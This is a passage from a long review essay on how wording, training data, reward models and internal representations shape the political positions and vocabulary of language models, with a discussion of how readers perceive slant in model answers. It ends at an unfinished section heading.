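The premise effect is larger, but it is weaker evidence that wording changes a model's position. In the multiple-choice format, the two premises are separate claims, and a model can reasonably agree with both. For example, immigrants might lower wages in some jobs and also pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits.

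The scoring counts such agreement as an effect. If A is a model's average agreement with the pro-side claims and B its average agreement with the anti-side ones, the researchers reverse the second score to 6 − B, and the effect is

A − (6 − B) = A + B − 6

For the open-weight models, A was 4.29 and B was 2.47, which gives a score of 0.76. A model that strongly agreed with every statement would get the highest possible score, 4, without changing its position on anything. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't establish a change in a fixed policy preference. In 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, the open-weight models agreed on average with both sets of claims, and these cases account for 38% of the effect.

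The free-text version has a different problem. When it asks, for example, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", a model that lists some ways has done what the user asked, but a judge will probably score the answer as anti-immigration. The terminology pairs are a better test because both wordings in a pair propose the same policy, so a model that tends to agree with everything would agree with both and show no effect.

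### Terms compared with a declared ideology

A loaded term may change a model's answer partly by revealing the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models defer to a questioner's apparent views, and someone who writes "illegal immigrants" is more likely to be conservative. The experiment with user descriptions helps test this explanation, using 2,700 profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Only stated ideology had a large effect. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 points for Command A and by up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

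Stating the user's ideology moved three of the open-weight models less than the terms did in multiple choice: 1.15 against 1.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 1.12 against 1.27 for Llama 4 Scout, and 0.83 against 1.19 for Command A. If a term worked only as a clue to the user's politics, it should not move a model further than an outright statement of those politics, so deference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen 3.6 27B showed the reverse pattern, with 1.48 for ideology and 0.51 for terms. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions.

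A direct test would have a self-described progressive ask about "illegal immigrants", so that the declared ideology and the term conflict. Deference would be the better explanation if the model's answer followed the declared ideology, while the term's content or associations would matter more if the answer followed the term.

### Changing the grammar and keeping the meaning

Models might also react to almost any change in wording, political or not. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, changed the grammar of political statements but kept the main vocabulary. They took 239 statements from websites that help voters compare parties and rewrote them in six ways, four that keep the meaning and two that reverse it. Some statements could not be rewritten in all six ways.

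Small open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7, answering each version 30 times. The table covers the four rewrites that keep the meaning, illustrated with variations on an invented statement, "The government should tax wealth". The shifts are root mean squares (the square root of the average squared difference between answers to the original and the rewrite), so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out.

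| Rewrite | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced by verb and noun | The government should put a tax on wealth. | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | Wealth should be taxed by the government. | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| "What" sentence | What the government should tax is wealth. | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| "It is" sentence | It is wealth that the government should tax. | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

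These shifts were mostly larger than the random variation between runs. Some of them may still be reasonable, because "It is wealth that the government should tax" suggests taxing wealth rather than something else, such as income. The rewrite that changes the emphasis least produced the smallest shifts in all four models. Huang and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand but accept that small changes in meaning may remain.

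The other two rewrites reverse the meaning, either by adding "not" or by substituting an opposite, as in "The government should exempt wealth from tax". A consistent model would agree with one version and disagree with the other, but the models sometimes agreed with both or disagreed with both. Among pairs where both answers were clear, the error rate for the worse of these two rewrites was 27.0% for Gemma 3 4B, 23.0% for Qwen3 4B, 19.0% for Gemma 3 12B and 14.3% for Qwen3 14B.

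The larger models were more consistent but gave fewer clear answers. Gemma 3 4B took a clear side almost every time, while Gemma 3 12B did so only slightly more than half the time. Part of the improvement in consistency may just come from answers moving towards the middle of the scale. Huang and colleagues also traced where in the networks the shifts arise.

The grammatical shifts are too large to ignore, but they aren't directly comparable with the POLI-SHIFT figures. They have no direction, so some may push a model left and others right, and much of the effect could average out over a long questionnaire. Loaded terms, however, push answers towards a particular side, so asking more questions won't remove their effect if all the questions use one side's vocabulary.

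### The 2021 experiment on biased sentences

Patel and Pavlick tried an earlier version of this idea in 2021, using Wikipedia edits meant to make wording neutral. They took 11,735 pairs of sentences that differed by at most five words and had four sizes of GPT-2 continue each sentence three times. In one pair, a man "was coerced into accepting" a plea bargain in the original sentence and "accepted" it in the edited one.

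Some kinds of biased wording carried over into the continuations. After the unedited sentences, GPT-2 wrote more hedges, such as "apparently", and more verbs like "coerced" that imply whether something happened. It used verbs like "claimed" and "revealed" about equally often after both versions. Even the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, showed the pattern. In a later test on GPT-3, 46% of the continuations of unedited sentences were negative in tone and 23% were positive, compared with 30% and 16% for edited sentences.

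None of this is surprising in a base model. POLI-SHIFT adds that loaded words can also affect which side an instruction-tuned model takes.

### When a shift is a reasonable reading

A loaded term often implies a claim. In one POLI-SHIFT pair about Ukraine, both versions propose that Britain provide military assistance. One describes this as helping "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other as helping "the Kiev regime" in response to a "special military operation". The first version presupposes that Russia attacked without provocation, and someone who accepted that would have more reason to support the aid.

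In linguistics, a presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that the claim survives when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. Listeners can accommodate the claim by going along with it or reject it by objecting. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß tested how language models respond to German political questions that presuppose something false. One question asked whether voters resented the AfD, a far-right party, for not supporting permanent border controls. The AfD does support them, but Llama 3 8B replied that there were signs many voters were angry about the party's opposition to them.

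That answer is plainly a mistake, but it is harder to say what a model should do with contested terms. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" may not cover the same people, since some readers would include asylum seekers in one group but not the other. A model that supports legal status for only one of the groups could be answering two slightly different questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their terms are not always equivalent and present their result as sensitivity to loaded wording.

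This defence works less well for Ukraine. The two versions clearly refer to the same war, and the user's choice of words does not change what happened in it. A well-informed model should recommend the same policy both times, and might add that the description is disputed. It can add this in free text but not on a five-point scale, which may be one reason the terminology effect was smaller in free text.

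### The user's words and the model's words

Even a large terminology effect wouldn't show that a model's own vocabulary matches its positions. When asked about "illegal immigrants", one model might take a more right-leaning position, which is a terminology effect, but write "people without legal status" throughout its answer. Another might repeat the right-coded term "illegal immigrants" in every sentence but continue to recommend a path to citizenship, which would show no terminology effect.

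Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored only the positions taken in the free-text answers and did not report how often the models repeated the user's terms. Patel and Pavlick did count biased words in the continuations, but their word categories, such as hedges, aren't specific to a political side.

Research on ordinary conversation suggests that models pick up their partner's language. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) finds that in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, the model adapted its wording to users significantly more than users adapted theirs to the model. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares open-weight models with people by scoring how new the wording of each reply is. A lower score means the reply stays closer to the partner's words. People scored 0.757, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 0.728 and its base version 0.678. The instruction-tuned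 Gemma 3 12B scored 0.760, about the same as people. Neither study looked at partisan terms, and models may have learned to be more careful with those.

Researchers could fill this gap by counting rival names in each POLI-SHIFT answer. They could then check whether the answers that adopted the user's term were also the ones whose position changed. To test the effect of a model's own words, they could instead keep the question neutral, instruct the model to use one side's terms in its answer, and see whether its conclusion changed.

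### What auditors should do about wording

An auditor who writes every question in one side's vocabulary will measure the effect of that vocabulary along with the model's usual position. Supposedly neutral wording can also affect the answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares prompts built from fixed templates with more natural ones that a language model wrote from real examples. It tests only closed models. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral template prompts were 0.48 points from the centre on average, compared with 0.07 for the natural prompts.

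Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference. The templates' neutral phrase for the war was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and Chalkidis argues that the model treated it as implying that the invasion was unjustified. But "invasion" is an accurate term, and the natural prompts may have encouraged more hedging, so neither figure is necessarily the model's true lean. Two careful auditors using different prompts could reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

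Rewording can also change a comparison between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Political Compass Test to five models in English and Spanish. With the official wording, only Mistral Large had an economic score that was reliably further left in Spanish than in English. With paraphrased statements, four of the five models did.

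The wording of the instructions may matter less than the wording of the issue. Aldahoul and colleagues varied the instructions, for example asking models to imagine being a voter or to respond "as an LLM", but kept the policy questions the same. The "as an LLM" version disrupted the answers most, partly because several models then declined to take a position. Among the 33 models that still answered at least half the questions in every version, average agreement with the original answers stayed above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

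The simplest precaution is to ask each question in both sides' terms and report the average and the gap, though the average may differ from the answer to a neutral question. Across terms and premises in nine of the POLI-SHIFT models, pro-side wording moved answers 0.74 points above the survey baseline and anti-side wording moved them only 0.23 points below it, so the midpoint was about a quarter of a point towards the pro side. The survey questions weren't exact counterparts of the loaded ones, which may explain some of the difference. Including a plain version of every question, and several paraphrases of each version, would make it easier to check whether the average matches the neutral answer.

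The gap is worth reporting separately because models with different gaps can have the same average. A model that answers 3 to both versions has the same average as one that answers 4 to one and 2 to the other, but only the first gives liberal and conservative users the same answer.

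## Evidence from model internals and training data

Rewording a question can show that a loaded term affects a model's position, but not whether the model's own partisan words and positions have a common source. Researchers can look for that source inside the network if the weights are public, and in the training data if that is public. In one Llama model, changing a single internal pattern altered positions, cited sources and descriptions of politicians, though not always in the expected direction. An experiment with Chinese state media provides fairly strong evidence linking positions to pre-training, but the evidence on vocabulary is weaker.

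### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) collected these activations for 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. At each layer, Tam trained a linear probe to predict the author's party. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total predicts a Republican author, and a low total predicts a Democratic one. The weights define a direction, and moving a tweet's activations along it raises the total.

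The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it would give a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets left out of its training, the AUC was 0.935. Cohen's d, the gap between the two parties' average scores measured in standard deviations, was 1.94.

When Tam asked Llama for the author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam points out that many tweets contain no clue, such as a senator's annual "Happy Festivus", but that can't explain the whole gap between Llama's answers and the probe's results. If a third of each party's tweets contained no clue and the probe ranked all the others perfectly, its AUC would be about 0.945. A model that recognised every clue and guessed the rest would then be right 83% of the time. With more uninformative tweets,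 the AUC couldn't be this high.

Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. But the probe was trained on a huge set of labelled tweets, so it may also have learned clues that Llama never connects with party, such as the catchphrases of particular members. Tam doesn't report testing the probe on members whose tweets it had never seen, or comparing it with a classifier that only counts words. If word counts did almost as well, the high AUC would be weak evidence that Llama encodes ideology.

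Tam's probes at the first few layers did little better than chance. They used the activations at each tweet's last token, which in the earliest layers contain little information about the words before it, so the low scores don't show that a tweet's vocabulary is a poor predictor of party. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) reports that early layers capture lexical patterns and middle layers carry the strongest ideological signals. Together, the two results don't establish that models represent wording and ideology at different depths.

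### What steering changed

A direction can separate two groups of texts without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while Llama completed sentences, a technique called steering. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. Amplification pushes them along it toward the political left or right, here by 15–30% of their overall length.

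Suppose there are two activations instead of 4,096, with values (3, 4), and the partisan direction is the first number. Ablation sets that number to 0, giving (0, 4). The length of (3, 4) is 5, so a push of 20% of that length adds or subtracts 1, giving (4, 4) for a push toward the political right or (2, 4) for a push toward the left.

Tam tried this on 150 prompts and prints the results for five openly political ones.

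| Subject | Steered left | Steered right | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All | Fairer and more effective health coverage | "A nightmare for taxpayers" | Position |
| $15 minimum wage | Higher earnings, citing the Economic Policy Institute | Higher costs for families, citing the Cato Institute | Position and source |
| Repealing Obamacare | "Reckless", in words attributed to the Democrat Harry Reid | Higher costs for sick people, with medical charities opposed | Source; both oppose repeal |
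| Packing the Supreme Court | A "grave threat", in words attributed to Barack Obama | "A power grab by Trump", then a defence of adding judges as constitutional | Position, but not as expected |
| Bernie Sanders | "A champion of the working class" | "The radical left", but a moderate in Vermont | Description |

Steering can therefore change both positions and wording. The printed examples are less consistent than Tam's description of the effects as systematic and predictable. Adding judges to the Supreme Court is mainly a Democratic idea, yet steering left produced an attack on it. On a prompt about the challenges facing young people, steering right produced a call for affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, which sounds more like a Democratic speech.

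Ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text either. The ablated model wrote a plain biographical line about Sanders but called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along several directions, or that later layers may restore what ablation removed.

The paper gives no count of how often positions, sources or partisan terms changed across the 150 prompts. It also reports no comparison with random pushes of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance alters the text. Some of the changes are harmful whatever their direction, because steered answers attributed specific statements to real politicians and doctors that Tam could not trace to anything they had said.

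Steering has also worked on other models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the political positions of instruction-tuned models in several languages by adjusting selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between words. This is stronger evidence that positions can be steered than that they are linked to word choice.

### Ideology, topic or style?

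The probe's labels are the parties of the people who wrote the tweets, so anything that differs between the parties can improve its accuracy. That includes what members believe, what they talk about, how they attack opponents and which words they use.

Tam looked for these ingredients with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Tam's had 32,768 features and used at most 64 at a time. At layer 18, a probe using only these features had an AUC of 0.911, so the features captured most of the partisan signal.

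Five of the ten features with the most weight in that probe were recognisably political. One responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to talk of voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. The other five features were harder to interpret. One responded to angry rhetoric from both parties, and its top 30 tweets split 16 to 14.

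Tam describes the five political features as talking points, but they look like mixtures of topic, position and style. "Voting rights" is also one of the Democratic phrases on Rozado's list, so the probe has the same problem as an ordinary phrase count. Answers to some prompts without political content give the same impression. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other affordable cities when steered right. These answers reflect associations with each party's supporters more than a view on policy.

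A researcher could use sentences like the invented immigration answers to test whether wording and conclusions have a common source inside the model. The researcher would find one direction from pairs that differ only in wording, like A and D, and another from pairs that differ only in their conclusion, like B and D. If the two directions were nearly the same, and steering along either changed both wording and conclusions, that would be strong evidence of a common source. If steering along the first changed only wording and steering along the second changed only conclusions, the two would be largely separate inside the model.

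Tam also argues that the model infers a user's politics and adjusts its answers to match. Törnberg and Schimmel's results make that plausible, but Tam's experiments don't test it, because Tam changed the activations directly and did not check whether a conservative user's message changes them in the same way.

### Where changes of grammar take effect

In their study of grammatical rewrites, Huang and colleagues also examined model internals, but started from stated positions. They ran each model on an original statement and on a rewritten one, such as the passive version. Using activation patching, a form of causal tracing, they then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's rating returned to its original value. A restoration score of 1 means the original distribution of ratings came back completely, and 0 means patching had no effect.

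Copying a layer's whole output worked best in the middle and later layers. Copying only the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part worked much less well. The results looked similar for different rewrites, including those that reversed a statement's meaning, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the shifts reach the final rating by largely the same route.

Strong restoration in the late layers is partly guaranteed. Huang and colleagues patched only the last position in the prompt, and the final layer's output at that position determines the rating, so copying it must restore the original answer. The strong restoration before the final layer is more informative. Even so, they acknowledge that they found where the original answer can be restored, not where the shift begins. The effect of a passive verb may start much earlier, at the verb itself.

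Both studies point to the middle of the network or later, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because one study concerns the party of a tweet's author, the other concerns a number from 1 to 7, and neither tested partisan synonyms.

### Political documents in the training data

Ceron and colleagues looked for the source of models' positions in the training corpora of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which don't overlap. They randomly sampled up to 500,000 documents per corpus and used all of the smallest one. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as text that wasn't in English.

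Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with Gemma breaking ties. "Neutral" covered both apolitical documents and political ones with no evident lean. The last column gives the correlation between the positions in the documents and each model's answers to statements on eight policy issues.

| Training data | Stage | Left | Right | Left per right | Correlation with model |
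|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example dialogues | OLMo 3 instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

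The later training data contained less political material than the pre-training data, but that material was much more lopsided. The example dialogues took stronger positions than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues. OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, which suggests that instruction tuning strengthened an existing lean.

The finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones is fairly reliable. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they probably undercounted left-leaning documents. Ceron and colleagues also sorted news articles by the known lean of their outlets, without using the classifier, and found an imbalance in the same direction in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

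Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Pythia's is not statistically significant. The positions in the four pre-training corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The correlations can't show which documents or which stage of training produced a position, and Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish cause.

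A large share of left-leaning documents in the preference pairs would push the model left only if the preferred answers leaned further left than the rejected ones.

The topics in the training data may influence a model's political vocabulary. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones were more often about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model trained on this mixture would be trained on more text about the left's usual subjects, and probably on more of its usual phrases. Researchers could check this by counting how often the left's and right's different terms for the same thing appear in the same samples.

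### Reward models that prefer left-leaning statements

In many versions of preference training, a separate reward model scores answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A political lean in the reward model could therefore carry over to the finished chatbot. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written each pair on one topic, with instructions to keep the style and length similar.

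All three reward models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest had the strongest lean, but the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Fulay and colleagues then asked whether the lean came from people's subjective preferences. They trained new reward models, built on three sizes of Pythia, to prefer true statements to false ones. The four training sets covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday truths. Little of this material was political, and the researchers removed the political content they found. The new models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training set.

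Writing style could also have caused the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both happened to contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give right-leaning statements lower scores because of their wording. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. If it had shown the same lean, wording would have been a likely explanation. It showed the same lean for the everyday truths but not for the other three sets, and the researchers conclude that style doesn't explain most of the lean.

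This test rules out only simple stylistic causes. The three-word model reflects only its small training set, whereas Pythia was pretrained on a vast amount of text and may associate "undocumented" with encyclopedias and "illegals" with angry forum posts. If training on facts led Pythia to score encyclopedic text higher, it could favour one side's vocabulary even though neither word appeared in the facts. Rewriting each political statement in the other side's terms, while keeping its position, would test for this.

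The lean also depended on the topic. The models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labour unions, and the ordinary reward models leaned left most strongly on climate change and animal rights. On taxation, both groups preferred right-leaning statements, which a general preference for left-leaning language would not easily explain.

The statements could also help show whether the probe in Llama detects more than choice of topic. Both statements in a pair cover the same topic, so the probe could not distinguish left from right by topic alone.

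Fulay and colleagues did not establish where the lean comes from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, to score every word in the model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

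The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, including versions with no instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. The difference narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and even that wasn't enough for models built on Qwen.

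This is good evidence that preferences for particular words can carry over from pre-training into a reward model. But freedom and love are not opposite ends of American politics, and choosing one as the greatest thing ever expresses a value as well as a preference for a word. The study makes pre-training a plausible source of the political lean in reward models, though it did not test whether pre-training causes that lean.

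### Official phrases and favourable judgements

Chinese state media are useful for studying wording and judgement together, because the government scripts some articles and many newspapers print them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 state-scripted or state-selected articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other sites had copied the text widely.

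To test whether models had memorised this language, the researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five closed models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages. In a later rerun, newer models completed substantially more. These results show that official wording gets into models, but not that models choose it in their answers.

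Waight and colleagues tested how training data affects the judgements of an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B. They continued its pre-training on state-scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave each version standard English-language instruction tuning. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sources also made answers more favourable, but by less. Because the researchers chose the training text, these results are evidence that it caused the shift. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

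In one example, wording and position changed together. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on scripted news, it called China a democratic country and said its system reflected "people's democracy", an official term. The model trained on other state-controlled news also denied that China was an autocracy but described its system as a hybrid.

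The study doesn't show how often this happens. It tested memorised phrases in closed models and favourable judgements in Llama, but reports no count of official terms in Llama's answers. Such a count would show whether the most favourable answers also used official terms most often, or whether Llama had learned to make favourable judgements without using those terms.

The effect on judgements may be larger in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. *Cross-National Audit*, by the same team as the China study, repeats that study's 37-country comparison on newer models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. It again finds more favourable answers in the local language where the press is less free. The comparison is correlational and leaves out refusals, which made up a third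 of V4 Pro's results.

### Which stage of training affects which level?

| Level | Stage | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pre-training | Models complete official phrases | Observational |
| Wording | Pre-training | Word preferences persist in reward models | Partly experimental, but not about left and right |
| Position | Pre-training | Scripted news makes Llama more favourable to China's government | Experimental |
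| Position | Pre-training and instruction tuning | Positions in the data match those of the models | Correlational |
| Position | Preference training | Reward models score left-leaning statements higher | Direct for reward models; effect on chatbots untested |

Pre-training is the only training stage that evidence links to both word choice and stated positions, so it is the most likely common source of slant in both. But the evidence comes from different models and concerns different kinds of politics. None of these studies links emphasis to a particular stage of training.

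OLMo 3 would allow a direct test of whether word choice and stated positions have the same source, because its developer has published versions from successive stages of training. Researchers could give every version the same policy prompts, adapted so that the base model could complete them, and record which of the competing names for each policy it uses and which positions it takes. If instruction tuning changed the positions but not the names, the word choice would appear to be left over from pre-training. If both changed together on the same issues, a common source would be much more likely.

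## How readers respond to wording and to positions

The evidence suggests that readers respond to political slant, which phrase counts, stance labels and lists of arguments can't show because they describe only the text. Views on immigration shifted slightly in parts of the United States where newspapers used a loaded term less often, and Americans of both parties see a left-wing slant in most leading models. However, the studies of language models changed words, arguments and conclusions together, so they can't show which of these readers responded to.

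### The Associated Press ban on "illegal immigrant"

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose reports many American outlets publish with few or no changes. Its guidelines recommended the term "illegal immigrant" until April 2013, when it abruptly banned the term from its copy. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) used the ban to measure how much one term affects public opinion.

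The effect of wording is normally hard to isolate, because a newspaper that changes its vocabulary may be changing its politics as well. The AP's ban on "illegal immigrant" changed the language of outlets that had not decided to change it themselves. In outlets that relied on the AP more than most, the share of articles about immigrants containing the term fell by 7.2 percentage points more than in the others.

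Djourelova then checked whether the rest of the coverage had changed. She scored each outlet with Gentzkow and Shapiro's method, using phrases from congressional speeches that mention immigrants. Outlets that relied on the AP moved towards Democratic language (−0.024 per unit of her reliance measure) when the list included the banned term and its substitutes, but the shift was almost zero (−0.001) when it left them out. The tone of the remaining text and the amount of coverage also barely changed.

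These checks count phrases and score adjectives, so they could miss a change in which facts the articles reported. The phrase score is also noisy. When Djourelova tested the version of the score that excludes the term on members of Congress, only about 29% of its variation reflected their ideology.

After the ban, journalists mostly didn't replace the term "illegal immigrants". Approved phrases such as "living in the country illegally" made up for less than a fifth of the fall in its use. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), the AP's own reports largely stopped referring to legal status directly. The ban therefore changed emphasis as well as word choice, because someone who reads "immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" sees a milder term and doesn't learn the immigrants' legal status.

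To measure the effect on opinion, Djourelova used survey answers from about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties. After the ban, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in local newspapers' reliance on the AP. That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The survey question didn't contain the banned term, so people weren't simply reacting to the term in the question.

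Several checks suggest that the ban caused the shift. The shift doesn't appear in the surveys before 2013, and it disappears when the analysis uses reliance on Reuters, another news agency, instead of reliance on the AP. Views on nine other subjects, including abortion and taxes, didn't change, and neither did the Republican share of the vote. Djourelova found larger effects among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, where people may have depended more on the news for their impressions.

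The estimate covers everyone in a county, but only 54% of respondents said they read a newspaper, so the effect on readers may be larger. The effect also varied across immigration policies. None of the yearly estimates is statistically significant for granting legal status, the issue in the earlier invented answers.

### Changing a label and changing a fact

Survey experiments are a cleaner test because the researcher controls every word. Djourelova collected results from several and separated "equivalence" frames, which use different names for the same group, from "emphasis" frames, which highlight different aspects of the subject. The percentages are the change in negative views of immigrants or support for restrictive policies under the first wording, relative to the second.

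| First wording | Second wording | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented workers | Illegal aliens | equivalence | −10.6% |
| Undocumented immigrants | Illegal immigrants | equivalence | −9.1%, −8.1% and no effect in three experiments |
| Illegal or undocumented immigrants | Illegal aliens | equivalence | +12.7% |
| Latino immigrants | Undocumented Latino immigrants | emphasis | −6.3% |
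| Opportunity to become a citizen | Amnesty | emphasis | −17.8% |
| Immigrants | Illegal immigrants | emphasis | −29.1% |

Another experiment found no difference in responses to "undocumented", "illegal" and "unauthorized" immigrants, but it did find the 17.8% difference between "amnesty" and an opportunity to become a citizen. The experiment that found a 29.1% difference between "immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" found only a 9.1% difference between "undocumented" and "illegal". In both experiments, changing the emphasis had a larger effect than changing the label.

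This result makes sense because "immigrants" includes people who are in the country legally, so respondents had a different group in mind. It also suggests that much of the AP effect could come from leaving out legal status. For language models, swapping "illegal" for "undocumented" may therefore influence readers less than changing the facts around either word.

### Perceived slant in answers from 24 models

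The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how Americans perceive model output. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Respondents compared pairs of answers from different models and judged their slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations.

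On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Google's models and DeepSeek's open-weight models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. DeepSeek's answers may still have been slanted on individual topics, since left-leaning answers on some could cancel out right-leaning ones on others. DeepSeek-R1 did lean left on Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires.

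Alibaba's answer on the death penalty came across as left-leaning. It recommended abolition, which it said "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention deterrence or victims' families. The quoted sentence contains no obvious partisan phrase, so a count of partisan phrases might well have missed the slant.

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the direction of the slant. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. If people had judged each answer only by its distance from their own views, Democrats should have seen far less left-wing slant.

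The researchers repeated the survey with models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents now rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning model and Gemini as the only major model without a noticeable lean. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models compared. Hall's example of an answer that people saw as quite left-wing is one about the death penalty from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Such results can date quickly, since the top of the ranking changed between the two surveys, and all these models are now more than a year old.

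### What the neutrality prompt changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. This reduced the perceived left-wing slant, especially among Republicans, and people rated the new answers as better. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states disagree. Neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful".

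The prompt therefore changed conclusions, arguments and vocabulary together. Readers may have liked the second set of arguments, the missing recommendation or the cautious tone. The comparisons between models have the same problem, because two models' answers to one question can differ in every respect. The design can show whether people see a slant, but not which feature of the text they reacted to.

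The existing ratings are public, so researchers could label each answer's conclusion, count its partisan phrases and list its arguments, then check which of these best predicts the perceived slant. But if left-leaning conclusions usually appear alongside left-coded words, even 180,126 ratings might not be enough to separate their effects.

### Do readers agree with textual measures?

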